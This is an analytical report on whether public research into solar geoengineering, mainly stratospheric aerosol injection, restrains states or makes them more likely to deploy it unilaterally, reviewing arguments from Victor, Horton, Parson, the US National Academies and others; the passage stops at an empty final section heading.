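# Whether research into a dangerous technology makes states more or less likely to use it alone

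## What the question asks and which states could act alone

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. Many researchers call it solar radiation modification, or SRM. The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. No state has done this on a scale that would change the global climate, but the method looks cheap and powerful enough that a large country might try it without other countries' consent.

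Suppose that a government facing severe heat is considering stratospheric aerosol injection, and that other governments must decide whether to pay for public research on it. Research might deter the government by showing everyone what the spraying would do to rainfall and harvests. It might also make the method easier to use and more respectable. Both views have defenders. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, recommend scientific collaboration between the United States and China to reach a common understanding of costs and risks. Northeastern University's *Toward Dangerous US Unilateralism on Solar Geoengineering*, an extract from a journal article about a US National Academies report on research, takes the opposite view. It warns that unless Washington first sets up international governance and public participation, the report will have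 "opened the door for the US to unilaterally shape and advance" the technology.

People have similar disagreements about nuclear, biological and AI research. They argue the point most openly over solar geoengineering, so it is the main case in this report.

### How the method would work

Aircraft would carry sulfur dioxide, or another sulfur compound, to the lower stratosphere at around 20 km and release it. The gas would form tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, which reflect a little of the incoming sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions do the same, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo is the usual demonstration that this cools the planet. For global coverage, the aircraft would fly in the tropics or subtropics. Horton and colleagues estimate that 1°C of cooling would require between one and ten million tonnes of sulfur a year. They put the direct cost of a large programme in the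 tens of billions of dollars annually, which major economies could afford.

The particles fall out of the atmosphere within about two years, according to *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026) from CSEi, a University of Chicago research initiative. Spraying therefore has to continue for as long as the warming it is meant to cancel. If it stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas concentrations were still high, the warming it had masked would return much faster than it first built up, an effect known as termination shock. CleanTechnica (2026) puts the necessary commitment at a century or more, though the true figure depends on how quickly emissions fall and how much cooling a programme supplies.

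If a state sprayed particles in only one hemisphere, the tropical rain belt would move away from that hemisphere, which would be cooler, with large losses of rain in some places and large gains in others. Climate models agree well on this, as Joshua Horton, the lead author of the 2025 study, explains in *Unilateral Deployment*, an article for SRM360, an information site on the subject. He also warns that other governments might answer an unannounced programme with sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes, or might start programmes of their own.

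### Unilateral action, deployment and research

Deployment here means using a technology at a scale meant to have its full effect, as opposed to testing it. Unilateral action means use by one state, or a small group of states, without broad agreement from the others it affects. The definition includes small groups because three or four governments could disregard the rest of the world as thoroughly as one could.

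"Research" needs dividing up, since a government might react quite differently to different work.

- **Consequence research** is study of what a technology would do to the world, including its harms. A simulation of the monsoon under stratospheric spraying is an example.
- **Capability research** makes the technology cheaper, more effective or easier to build. An engine that runs for hours at 20 km under a heavy load would count.
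- **Monitoring research** is work on detecting use and showing who was responsible. In May 2026 the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) listed a paper on whether uninvolved parties could detect a covert injection programme with effects across borders.

Research into a technology's consequences can encourage states to use it, although a reasonable first guess is that consequence and monitoring research restrain states while capability research encourages them. Findings about harm may reassure a ruthless government if the harm would fall mostly on its neighbours, or a cautious one if the harm is smaller than people feared. Some projects also belong to more than one category. Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* describes a study that examined the cost and practicalities of a hypothetical programme and whether anyone could keep such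 a programme secret. The study could be useful both to someone planning deployment and to an intelligence analyst watching for it.

The effect of research also depends on how open it is. Open research reaches rivals, critics and the countries that the technology would affect. Secret research informs only the government that pays for it, and a rival that suspects it exists may assume the worst. Research can also be partly open, as when a laboratory publishes its results but gives outsiders no say in what it studies. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, calls for inclusive and accountable oversight on behalf of communities around the world, as well as publication.

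A separate dispute is whether the prospect of solar geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. This concern is called "moral hazard", which Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, defines from the dictionary as a lack of incentive to guard against a risk when something, such as insurance, protects you from its consequences. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) lists it among its open questions, alongside who should control outdoor research and who should pay for damage. It differs from the question of whether research leads a state to act alone, because research could weaken emissions cuts everywhere without changing the chance of unilateral action, or change that chance without weakening the cuts.

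### Which states could deploy

The importance of this question depends on how many governments could act alone. Horton and colleagues answer that for one scenario, in which spraying lowers global temperature by 1°C by 2050 compared with a world without it. They consider the scenario extreme and do not recommend it, but chose it because some influential commentators contemplate something close to it.

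The study first argues that the scenario would need between just under a hundred and several hundred planes, with more than twice as many engines, able to carry heavy loads to altitudes where existing aircraft of that kind do not operate. Nobody makes such planes today, and only a few aerospace companies could design them. Those companies depend on their home governments for money and orders, so they would be unlikely to build the fleet against a government's wishes. For the same reason, the study considers it unlikely that a billionaire could buy a fleet and cool the planet alone. A deploying state would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres.

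| State | Leading airframe makers | Leading engine makers | Suitable airbases today |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Boeing, Lockheed, Northrop, Gulfstream | General Electric, Pratt & Whitney | Yes |
| China | COMAC | Aviation Industry Corporation of China | Yes, through projects abroad |
| France | Airbus, Dassault | Safran | Yes |
| Russia | United Aircraft Corporation | United Engine Corporation | Yes, but uncertain in future |
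| Germany | Airbus | MTU | No |
| United Kingdom | None listed | Rolls-Royce | Yes |
| Japan | None listed | Ishikawajima-Harima | No |
| Canada | Bombardier | None listed | No |
| Brazil | Embraer | None listed | Yes |
| India | Hindustan Aeronautics | None listed | Perhaps |

The list of ten is generous. Horton (2025) announced the study on a mailing list in *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*, and Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University replied that he would have left out Canada, India and Brazil. He argued that engines are harder than airframes to develop from scratch, and harder to buy from a country that does not want to sell. Wake Smith, one of the study's authors, agreed that engine-making is the rarer skill and said that an earlier draft had dwelt on the distinction. If a state had to make both engines and airframes at home, only the first five in the table would qualify.

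MacMartin also questioned whether the scenario is as reckless as the study implies. The planet is warming by about 0.25°C a decade, so with half a degree of added cooling per decade it would cool about as fast as it is now warming. Horton conceded that the study may have overstated the risks, which would make the scenario more relevant to policy and also more tempting.

The last step narrows the list from ten states to two by comparing their power. Horton and colleagues assume that the world is bipolar, with two states far ahead of all others, and that it will stay so until at least the middle of the century. Measured by purchasing power, the economies of China and the United States are each at least twice the size of India's, which comes third. Military spending fits the assumption less neatly, since China spends about a third as much as the United States, though Russia's budget is well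 under half of China's. Horton and colleagues infer from the two states' lead that only they could continue against strong opposition, and that either could stop a weaker state. Their example is India, whose drug manufacturers rely on Chinese ingredients and whose military relies on Russian parts. Russia in turn depends on China, and India's digital infrastructure is vulnerable to cyberattack by both superpowers.

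Deployment would probably happen if both superpowers favoured it and probably would not if both opposed it. If they disagreed, the authors think the outcome would be impossible to predict and possibly dangerous. They call these conclusions provisional and test them against three Cold War cases.

It is fair to assume strong opposition. *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, published by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign against the technology, reports that the environment ministers of all 54 African countries called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023 and renewed the call in 2025. According to the bipolar argument, though, such opposition could stop a major power only if a superpower took it up. The argument also assumes that the superpowers care. If neither Washington nor Beijing held a strong view, the other capable states would have much more room to act alone, as the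 study acknowledges.

The list depends more on the size and location of the deployment than on any of this. Horton and colleagues describe a "subscale" deployment, large enough to affect particles and sunlight worldwide but small enough for a state to argue that it does no significant harm across borders. All ten states could begin one, and the superpowers might not think it worth a confrontation. Once it began, opinions and government positions could shift in either direction. Regional use is also technically easier. The stratosphere begins lower near the poles, and according to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, a polar programme could use modified aircraft instead of a purpose-built fleet. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider large numbers of small high-altitude balloons, which even private groups could fly.

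Martin and Moore (2025) argue in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* that many states, and even some non-state actors, could afford stratospheric aerosol injection. Much of the apparent conflict with the finding about two states arises because that finding concerns only the ability to sustain a programme against hostile great powers, which is harder than paying for one or starting one.

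### Whether a capable state would want to act alone

The risk depends partly on whether a state is able to act alone. Some economists worry about a "free driver", the state that wants the most cooling and can impose that level on everyone because the method is so cheap. Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, called the general fear of unilateral action "largely misplaced". He said that it rested more on unexamined assumptions than on analysis of states' actual situation, which pushes them towards cooperation. He added that the fear had held back research by making people wary of field trials and by contributing to moratoria under two international conventions.

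His later article for SRM360 argues that a rational government that wanted cooling would look for partners, because the deploying state would face penalties at once, while the benefits would be uncertain, take years to appear and go to the whole world. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026) reported a researcher's similar finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

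If Horton is right, the risk that a state will act alone is already low, so research can do little to reduce it. That weakens the case for funding research as a means of restraint, although it may still be worth funding for other reasons. It does less to weaken the case against funding, because research could still raise the risk considerably.

Horton's two arguments are hard to combine. Fear of punishment should restrain India or Brazil, but it should least restrain the United States and China, the two states judged able to go ahead in his 2025 study. The main restraints on each superpower are the other one and whatever it would lose in trade and reputation.

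The calculation also assumes a calm leader who wants a cooler climate. Martin and Moore expect that worsening heat and frustration at the failure of collective action will make unilateral efforts more attractive. SRM360 acknowledges that leaders are not always fully rational, but argues that anyone contemplating decades of spraying will have weighed the drawbacks at least roughly. This argument is fairly convincing for the large scenario, because the aircraft would take many years to develop and panic rarely lasts that long. It is less convincing for a small or polar programme with modified planes. Capability research could shorten the delay in which a frightened government might reconsider.

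Other motives are harder to dismiss. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, now argues that a conspicuous and exclusive programme could signal a country's power, that this would make bigger deployments more likely, and that states might enter "prestige races". This qualifies the 2011 position, because a government gains less prestige from a programme it shares. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, want scholars to treat the technology as an instrument of power as well as a response to climate change. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly pursuing research for strategic advantage, and Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, reports that Washington and Beijing have begun to frame atmospheric modification as a matter of national security.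 None of these works shows that a government has decided to deploy, but they make it unsafe to assume that a state will weigh only the benefits of cooling against the cost of sanctions. A study of rainfall may have little influence on a state with other aims.

### The evidence available

Several kinds of evidence bear on how research affects such decisions. Theorists use formal models to work out what a rational state would do if it knew more or less. Laboratory games and crisis simulations put people in the position of decision-makers, and surveys record what people say they would support. Historians can trace how earlier research affected governments that were considering nuclear tests, germ weapons or experiments in space. Statistical studies compare many countries, mostly in the nuclear field. The solar geoengineering and AI programmes now running also provide evidence.

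None of this evidence shows what the same state would have done without the research. No government has yet deployed solar geoengineering, so there are no users to compare with non-users. Where states have adopted a technology, such as nuclear weapons, they did not take up research at random. Governments already drawn to a weapon were the most likely to study it, so a link between research and later use may reflect that original interest. Restraint is also hard to observe, because a government that reads a study and drops an idea may leave no record of doing so. Models avoid these problems by assuming how states choose, which is part of what is in dispute. Games are limited because the players do not have to live with the climate that results from their choices.

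## The argument that open research restrains states

The argument that research restrains states goes back to two articles from the early years of policy interest in solar geoengineering. In *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering*, Victor (2008) argued that treaties are weak because the key countries' interests diverge and a government can easily stay out of an inconvenient agreement and act alone. He wanted to build norms instead, meaning shared expectations about acceptable conduct, written or unwritten. These would grow "bottom up" from active, open research and from assessments of the results. He expected this process to change what the key countries saw as their interests, after which they might accept binding rules.

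A year later he and four co-authors took the argument to a wider audience in *The Geoengineering Option* (Victor, Morgan and colleagues, 2009). They wrote that better understanding would make countries "less trigger-happy" and more inclined to deploy together than alone. They said one could read all the existing research during a transatlantic flight. They wanted the scientific academies of the leading industrialised and emerging countries to organise an open programme with government money, and eventually an international body with a large budget. Their argument covers only open, publicly funded research, and they feared that private developers competing for a lucrative market would get in the way of such research.

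With later additions, the argument rests on six mechanisms. Each needs a different premise, and some of the premises are much safer than others.

### Findings about side effects

The simplest mechanism is that research uncovers harm and so lowers the benefit a government expects from spraying. Victor and colleagues noted that rainfall and river flows dropped, particularly in the tropics, in the six to eighteen months after Mount Pinatubo erupted. They thought a better grasp of this danger would help persuade leaders in rain-sensitive regions not to rush into a poorly designed scheme. Their examples were parts of China and India, North Africa, the Middle East and the deserts of the south-western United States. Victor had also argued that a real programme would cost more than people assumed, because governments would combine the particles with other, costlier measures to offset the side effects.

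This works only if leaders currently overrate the method and the harm would fall on their own country. The second condition may hold where it matters most, since China and the United States both have regions on the list. But the 2009 article also warns that a government trying to alter its own climate might not assess, or even care about, the damage elsewhere. The argument about cost has a similar gap, since a reckless government could spray without paying for the extra measures a careful one would take, and leave its neighbours to cope.

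Leaders would also have to heed the findings. Victor himself later gave a reason to doubt that they would, in a brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018). He wrote that a leader with fragile public support and few restraints on power may deploy for the short-term gain of being seen to act. Such a leader gets much of that gain when deployment is announced, before any drought. Victor thought that more secure leaders would worry about long-term effects and relations with other countries. *Who Can Govern from a House on Fire?* adds that scientific assessments may not be a government's main motive, and that an "emergency" response may appeal to politicians whether or not scientists have set a threshold for one. Findings about harm therefore probably have most influence on secure governments that want a better climate, which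 were already less likely to act rashly.

Another problem for this argument is that research may produce favourable findings. The 2009 article predicted that serious study would show solar geoengineering to be a true last resort. *The Truth about Geoengineering* (2013), a follow-up by the same five authors, made a similar prediction about small field tests. Some later evidence points the other way. In the Harvard volume, David Keith and Peter Irvine reported strong evidence that a programme that spread its cooling evenly and offset about half of the warming influence of greenhouse gases would reduce the change in important climate variables in most places and increase it on only a small percentage of land. They added that their own biases had strongly shaped their summary, but a government that believed them would have less reason to hold back.

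Favourable findings about an even, moderate programme count against a crude one, such as spraying in a single hemisphere, so they make careless deployment less likely. But a superpower with airbases in both hemispheres could carry out the moderate programme by itself, so the findings do not make unilateral deployment less likely.

### Shared expectations

Governments that read the same findings may come to expect the same effects from deployment. They would then be less likely to misjudge one another, since a state considering spraying would know what its neighbours expected to lose. This is one reading of the claim that knowledge would lead countries to act together.

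Governments often disagree because they want different things, though the argument assumes they disagree because they know different things. Keith and Irvine point out that no way of deploying the technology would be best for everybody, and that some countries may prefer a warmer world. *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), a major US review by the National Academies of how to organise and govern such research, accepted that research cannot resolve differences in fundamental values, including how much certainty a government should have before it acts. Detailed regional forecasts might even divide governments that had been willing to cooperate when none of them knew whether it would gain or lose.

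The type of assessment matters too. In 2008, Victor doubted that the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science, would suit geoengineering. The panel is good at stating what most scientists agree on, but the most important things to assess in geoengineering are improbable, harmful and unexpected side effects. The 2009 article was more optimistic, predicting that the panel would synthesise the research in time. Victor's doubt seems better founded, because scientists are least likely to agree about the rare disasters that would most deter a government.

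Governments have also found it hard to commission a joint assessment. In 2019 sponsors withdrew a Swiss-backed proposal for a UN expert panel amid disagreements over wording, as Keith recounted in Project Syndicate. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on risks and opportunities, while a group led by African countries proposed a ban. Neither proposal succeeded, according to Lawfare (2024).

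### Standards, monitoring and blame

Open research can also produce standards for how large a test may be, what its organisers must publish and how outsiders can tell whether someone is spraying.

Monitoring restrains a state by making it likely that others will catch and blame it. Victor and colleagues thought victims could easily blame the side effects of spraying on whoever did it, whereas climate change results from centuries of emissions from all over the world. The National Academies committee was less confident. It expected that extreme weather would be very hard to attribute to a programme, because weather naturally varies so much.

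It is easier to show who sprayed than to show that the spraying caused a particular drought. According to the National Academies, a committee recommended in 2015 that scientists improve their measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, which could help reveal a secret programme. But the cause of a drought may stay in dispute for years. That would let the deploying state deny responsibility, but it would also let an angry neighbour blame it for almost any drought.

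Detection matters only if other states respond. Scott Barrett of Columbia University, writing in the Harvard volume, thinks they would. They might threaten sanctions, force or "counter-geoengineering" (action to cancel the cooling), or offer help with adapting to climate change in exchange for a halt. In the same volume, Victor suggested that Western democracies form a club to share information about possible programmes, rehearse their responses and develop countermeasures, such as catalysts that would remove the particles from the stratosphere. Research on countermeasures could deter a state more than a study of rainfall would, but it could also alarm rivals, who might not believe its purpose was defensive.

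Ethical standards have a more ambiguous effect, because defining irresponsible deployment also defines what counts as responsible. The 2009 article called for research to establish "responsible criteria" for both testing and deployment. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) acknowledges that such a framework could help normalise these interventions and let policymakers include them in climate policy. Daniel Bodansky, an international lawyer, observes in the Harvard volume that environmental principles such as equity seldom settle a case. States can use them to justify an action as well as to criticise it.

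A standard that requires other countries' consent discourages unilateral action, but one that requires only safety and disclosure might make it respectable. The National Academies committee compared two well-known sets of principles. The Oxford Principles call for, among other things, public participation, open publication, independent assessment of impacts and governance before deployment. A powerful state could claim to have met most of these on its own. The later Tollgate Principles would leave decisions to bodies that represent a global public, including future generations, and no single government could plausibly claim to be such a body.

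Neither set is binding, and Bodansky expects large powers to reject any procedure that would require them to ask permission. Still, some norms have developed roughly as Victor hoped. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, review the record from 2006 to 2024 and conclude that the field has much more governance than its reputation suggests.

### Trust between scientists and officials

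Joint work might create a network of scientists and officials who trust one another and could talk frankly if a programme seemed imminent. Victor and colleagues gave the example of nuclear scientists, who framed the options on nuclear testing and influenced important governments during the Cold War. The example is narrow, because those scientists were helping to limit tests by states that already had the bomb. The National Academies committee expected researchers in different countries to cooperate usefully even before there were formal global rules. Horton and colleagues' proposal for collaboration between the United States and China depends on a similar hope.

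Such a network can restrain a state only if it includes people from that state who have influence at home. Keith admitted in Project Syndicate that the field was small, that most of its members were white, male and based in Europe or America, and that groupthink was "a distinct possibility". He proposed recruiting more widely and having some teams design deployments while others look for ways the designs could go wrong. These changes should make the findings more credible to outsiders, but they would help less if a government decided in secret and for military reasons, because the scientists with foreign friends might be the last to hear of it. Members of a close network may also come to want the method used.

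### What a taboo would do

Some opponents of research want a categorical ban on geoengineering. Victor and colleagues replied that a taboo would obstruct useful research, leaving responsible countries less informed, while a formal prohibition would probably not stop "determined rogues". Barrett similarly argues that the countries likely to use solar geoengineering would choose not to join a treaty that prohibited it.

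This reasoning assumes that the dangerous states are the ones that ignore norms. That may be true of small programmes, but the states most likely to run a large one are the United States and China. Both have trade and reputations to lose, so a taboo could discourage them from acting alone even if neither had signed an agreement. A rogue state determined enough to ignore a ban could also ignore a research programme. The argument gives a good reason to think that bans are unreliable, but it does not show that research restrains anyone.

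States could also reject deployment and still permit research. The 2015 National Academies committee recommended something close to this. It supported a research programme but opposed deployment, at that time, on a scale that would alter the climate. McLaren and Corry (2025), in *Solar geoengineering research faces geopolitical deadlock*, go further and reverse Victor's order. They argue that the permissive "science first" approach has failed and that clashing geopolitical interests have made even research controversial. But governments seem to agree on not deploying, and McLaren and Corry think a deal on this basis might make coordinated, responsible research possible.

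Barrett also has more faith in law than Victor had in 2008. He thinks states would accept a treaty with basic rules about when and how to deploy, because every state wants the others to accept limits. Victor replied in his own 2018 brief that the more Western countries insist on having governance in place first, the more likely someone is to deploy without any. He still supported research as a source of norms, but he no longer assumed the world would wait for it. He judged unilateral deployment much more likely than coordinated deployment.

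### Acting in ignorance

The remaining argument is that a lack of research could make states more likely to misuse the technology. Bodansky and Parker made this case in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), after protests had led to the postponement of a small Harvard experiment in Sweden. Opponents had called the experiment the first step on a slippery slope to deployment. Bodansky and Parker answered that blocking safe experiments would create a "cliff edge" from which panicked states might leap. They cited research on ocean iron fertilization and Britain's record since 2009 as signs that research need not create enthusiasm. Keith had argued much the same in 2019. He found it plausible that a climate catastrophe before the middle of the century would prompt some governments to consider solar climate intervention, and thought that avoiding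 research now could increase the danger of misuse.

The argument's weakest premise is that a state that knows little about the technology could rush to use it, since only a small or polar programme could start without years of aircraft development. The argument also supports research into the technology's consequences far better than research into how to deploy it, because a forecast of drought gives a frightened cabinet a reason to wait and a finished aircraft design does not.

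Bodansky and Parker concede that research may show stratospheric aerosol injection to be feasible and safe, or may only reveal more uncertainty. They consider even more uncertainty an improvement, because policymakers would no longer mistake the method for an easy fix. This is reasonable if policymakers are calm, but in an emergency, advisers who want to act could present the same uncertainty as a reason to try.

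The claim that research would improve a decision to deploy is easier to defend than the claim that it would prevent one. A government that knew where to spray, how much to use and how to phase the programme out would probably do less damage, which is a real benefit, but it would do so by acting more competently rather than by holding back.

### The problem of trial deployment

Victor conceded in 2008 that meaningful research might require trial deployment, so that norms would reflect experience and "command respect through use". This is awkward for an argument about preventing deployment without agreement.

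The National Academies committee explained that small tests may not be enough because rainfall varies a great deal from year to year. To detect a change in regional rainfall, an experiment would have to alter the energy balance of a hemisphere or the whole globe for decades, which amounts to deployment. Small tests answer narrower questions, such as whether fine particles clump together in the stratosphere. According to Legal Planet's *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* (2021), the most controversial experiment then under discussion would have sprayed one or two kilograms of material. The lowest estimate for one year of 1°C cooling is a million tonnes of sulfur, at least 500 million times as much.

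Small tests therefore cannot directly produce the finding that ought to deter a drought-prone government. Climate models can forecast secondary effects such as changes in rainfall, but the committee thought they were unlikely to do so with high confidence. Small tests may improve the models, but they may also improve the method.

In their 2013 follow-up, Victor and colleagues proposed a "sharp line" between tests too small to have any noticeable or durable effect on the weather or climate and riskier tests. Such a line is workable. The National Academies committee suggested that each experiment release much less material than commonly accepted sources such as fireworks or commercial aircraft. But the 2013 article also describes small tests as essential for writing guidelines for larger experiments "down the road", so its line separates two stages of a programme without limiting it.

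If one state ran a trial large enough to measure its effect on rainfall, it would be acting unilaterally, whatever it called the project. The risk of termination shock would also make the trial hard to end. Many states could run the trial together, but they would first need the broad agreement that Victor expected research to help produce.

Scientists could learn some of the effects of spraying from volcanic eruptions without anyone deploying the technology. The 2009 article proposed that they measure the next major eruption with satellites and aircraft to see how it affects rainfall. Because volcanic particles soon fall out of the atmosphere, however, the measurements could not show what decades of spraying would do.

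### How far official reviews accept the argument

The National Academies committee took up much of this reasoning in 2021, though mostly as possibilities. It suggested that the United States spend $100–200 million on research over five years, plus roughly a fifth as much on governance and public engagement. It argued that policymakers might need the knowledge urgently if someone deployed the technology without broad international cooperation. Its view of treaties was close to Victor's. It doubted that international governance should begin with existing treaty bodies, because first multilateral agreements are often weak and global agreements have tended to grow out of national laws.

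The National Academies committee named two ways research could discourage deployment. Scientists might find the technology very difficult to predict and control. They might also find that nobody could tell for a long time whether it was working, so politicians would earn no credit for it while in office. The second point fits poorly with Victor's insecure leader, who gains from being seen to act and need not wait for results.

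The committee was just as explicit that research could encourage deployment. A programme might legitimise solar geoengineering or create a community with an interest in using it, and promising findings could increase the pressure to deploy. The committee found the likelihood of this hard to assess. It wanted research and governance to develop together, rejecting both "research first" and "governance first", with checkpoints at which researchers would need approval before moving to larger or outdoor work. Partly because of the concern about deployment, it advised keeping the research budget small compared with spending on other global change research.

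A later US report, which Lawfare quotes, made the more modest argument that a research programme would "enable better-informed decisions" about the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering as part of climate policy. This is easier to defend than the claim that research restrains states, because it holds whatever is decided. For the same reason, it does not assure other governments that a better-informed United States would hold back.

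## The argument that research makes states more likely to act

Opponents of solar geoengineering research often warn of a slippery slope, in which starting research makes later deployment more likely, even if deployment would be unwise. The phrase covers at least five processes. Research can make the technology cheaper and more capable, create jobs and institutions that depend on the work continuing, and draw the attention of governments that had not considered the option. It can also lead rivals to suspect a secret programme and start their own, and make using the technology look respectable. These processes work differently, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another, and openness reduces some while making others worse.

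### Lower costs and finer control

Capability research removes practical obstacles. Parson (2013), in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*, cited estimates of a few billion dollars a year for offsetting this century's projected warming, and expected research to lower the cost. Horton and colleagues later gave a figure of tens of billions, but the United States or China could afford either. A lower price therefore matters little for the two states most able to act alone, and more for weaker states and small programmes. The main obstacle for the superpowers is the lack of a suitable aircraft, so a serious effort to design one would do more to bring large-scale unilateral deployment closer than almost any amount of climate modelling.

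Better control over the effects could also divide governments. Parson expects their interests to be closest when the technology is crude. If the only choice is how much to cool the planet, and climate damage is widespread, states have reason to compromise. If engineers can direct the effects at particular regions, states have more to disagree about. China and India might want different patterns of rain and storms across the Himalayas. Parson speculates that the danger could be greatest with moderate control, because very fine control might let an operator improve the climate of many regions at once, provided everyone trusted the operator. Finer control would reduce side effects, but it would also let a state design a programme around its own needs, so it would have less reason to seek partners.

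A government with better equipment still needs a reason to use it. Parson points out that spraying depends on aircraft and bases that other states can see and attack, so even a state with a finished system would have to be ready to defend it.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is the build-up of money, careers, equipment and interests that makes a programme hard to stop. *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (Andow, 2023) lists the usual reasons to expect it, drawn from earlier work by Jamieson, Gardiner and Lin. Scientists generally want their projects to continue. People like to justify money they have already spent. A new programme usually creates institutions whose mission is to promote it, and even basic, safe research creates a group of scientists with a reason to lobby for the next stage. There may also be wider cultural pressure to develop any technology within reach.

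All of this makes use more likely, but not obviously use by one state alone. A lobby might be just as happy with an international programme. But if negotiations dragged on for years while a national agency's aircraft and staff stood idle, the agency would have good reason to argue for going ahead alone. A jointly owned programme could suffer from lock-in too, but several governments would have to agree to start it.

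Some experts doubt that the field has any such momentum. For *'Slippery slope' or 'uphill struggle'?*, Bellamy and Healey (2018) gathered sixteen people from government, industry, universities and civil society, most of them British, for a one-day workshop in London. Four groups drew up twenty-year timelines for research on four climate technologies, and two of the groups considered stratospheric aerosol injection. They foresaw so many difficulties that Bellamy and Healey called for governance that would responsibly encourage research rather than constrain it.

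This is weak evidence against lock-in. Two of the four technologies remove carbon dioxide from the air, which raises different political problems, and the workshop collected its participants' expectations without testing them. The field was also tiny, and Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, puts worldwide funding at just over $100 million between 2008 and 2021. Lock-in might not appear in a field that small even if it would soon appear in a national programme with its own aircraft.

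### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. A bomb blueprint is a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no such detail, because a general idea, or proof that something works, may be enough to guide a capable developer. An attention hazard comes from drawing an adversary's attention to information that is already public.

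Scientists proposed altering the climate to offset warming as early as the 1960s, so nobody can now keep the idea secret, but people can still draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and that defenders shorten the search when they discuss their worst vulnerabilities. Research can also attract officials who care little about the climate. According to Möller and Young, members of the US Congress at hearings on solar geoengineering have often asked whether rival powers were working on it rather than whether it could help with climate change.

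Data hazards arise mainly from research on misuse, so research into consequences is not always safe. McLaren (2024), in *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, argues that most climate modelling assumes a benevolent planner who only wants to limit climate change, and that policymakers also need to know what selfish, hostile or competing programmes would do. But he compares such studies with "gain of function" research in virology, where knowledge that could help fight a pandemic could also help someone start one. A study of which spraying pattern disrupts the monsoon would warn the countries that depend on it, but would also show their enemies how to disrupt it. Möller and Young have a similar concern about emulators, simplified climate models that can test many more scenarios than full ones.

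McLaren wants the research to continue, as do Möller and Young. McLaren would require ethical review, early checks for hostile uses and high standards of openness. He worries that research on misuse may become secret because security agencies want the knowledge but do not want to share it. Möller and Young argue that studying the worst cases in public allows scrutiny of information that states would otherwise produce in secret, and helps governments prepare safeguards, such as a hotline between leaders.

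*The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the world will need at least 50 years to overcome the problems of governing the technology, that research might uncover dangerous ways to manipulate the weather, and that a delay of a few decades has no obvious downside. This is reasonable if nobody will deploy the technology without agreement. But a state acting alone would not wait for the governance problems to be solved, and if research had been delayed, other governments might know too little to detect what it was doing or respond sensibly.

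Suppressing research has its own risks. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. A ban on open research might also leave secret research untouched. Parson notes that small experiments are hard to detect from a distance, since many would resemble weather modification or the side effects of aviation and shipping. A state could hide modelling and small tests, though not a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, and outsiders would have less public research to check its claims against.

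### Suspicion between rivals

Parson also warns that research can damage relations between states long before anyone deploys the technology, and the history of biological weapons can help to test this claim. If a government learns that a rival is developing the technology alone, keeping its results secret or claiming a legal right to act, it may conclude that the rival has hostile plans, or only that an independent capability must be worth having. Either conclusion is a reason to start its own programme. Once a major power had committed itself, other states would find it difficult and risky to stop that power. Parson found almost no binding law against any of this in 2013, and he thought about a dozen states could act alone.

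Widespread hostility to the technology and calls to ban it may also tempt supporters to pursue a national programme as the surest way to get the work done. Parson saw signs of this in American debate, where a few people had openly called for the United States to preserve its freedom of action.

Even an openly published programme might cause alarm. In a 2021 letter to *Science*, *The risks of solar geoengineering research*, Stephens, Kashwan and colleagues objected to the National Academies' proposal for a US programme. They wrote that the United States already led the field, and that other countries distrusted it because of its record on climate policy and its history of acting alone. They argued that fear of American unilateralism would therefore make governments more likely to treat the technology as a military or security matter. In a 2023 article, *Toward Dangerous US Unilateralism on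 Solar Geoengineering*, the same four scholars added that scientists would not decide on deployment, so the National Academies committee's good intentions offered little protection.

Publishing research shows other governments what Washington has learned, but it does not show them what Washington will do or give them any say in it. Stephens and colleagues want the United Nations to govern any research that goes ahead. Parson's more modest proposal is that the dozen or so states most able to act alone could begin at once with informal consultations, common standards of openness and joint work on how to assess the technology.

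Parson's plan looks more likely to prevent a race, because it includes the states that would race and does not depend on a global agreement. It would do less for countries that could not deploy the technology but would feel its effects. By 2024, governments had failed to agree even on a UN expert group, so insisting on UN control first could delay open research for years. The danger that both plans address is still largely a prediction. Parson calls his own discussion "unavoidably speculative", and the letter gives no example of a government that started a programme because it feared an American one.

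Defensive research could produce the same suspicion. McLaren reports that military and security circles are taking an interest in ways to detect and counter a rival's cooling, and he warns that other states could easily see the means of countering it as hostile. Mutual deterrence might then amount to a ban on deployment, while both sides kept acquiring the ability to break the ban.

### An instrument of power

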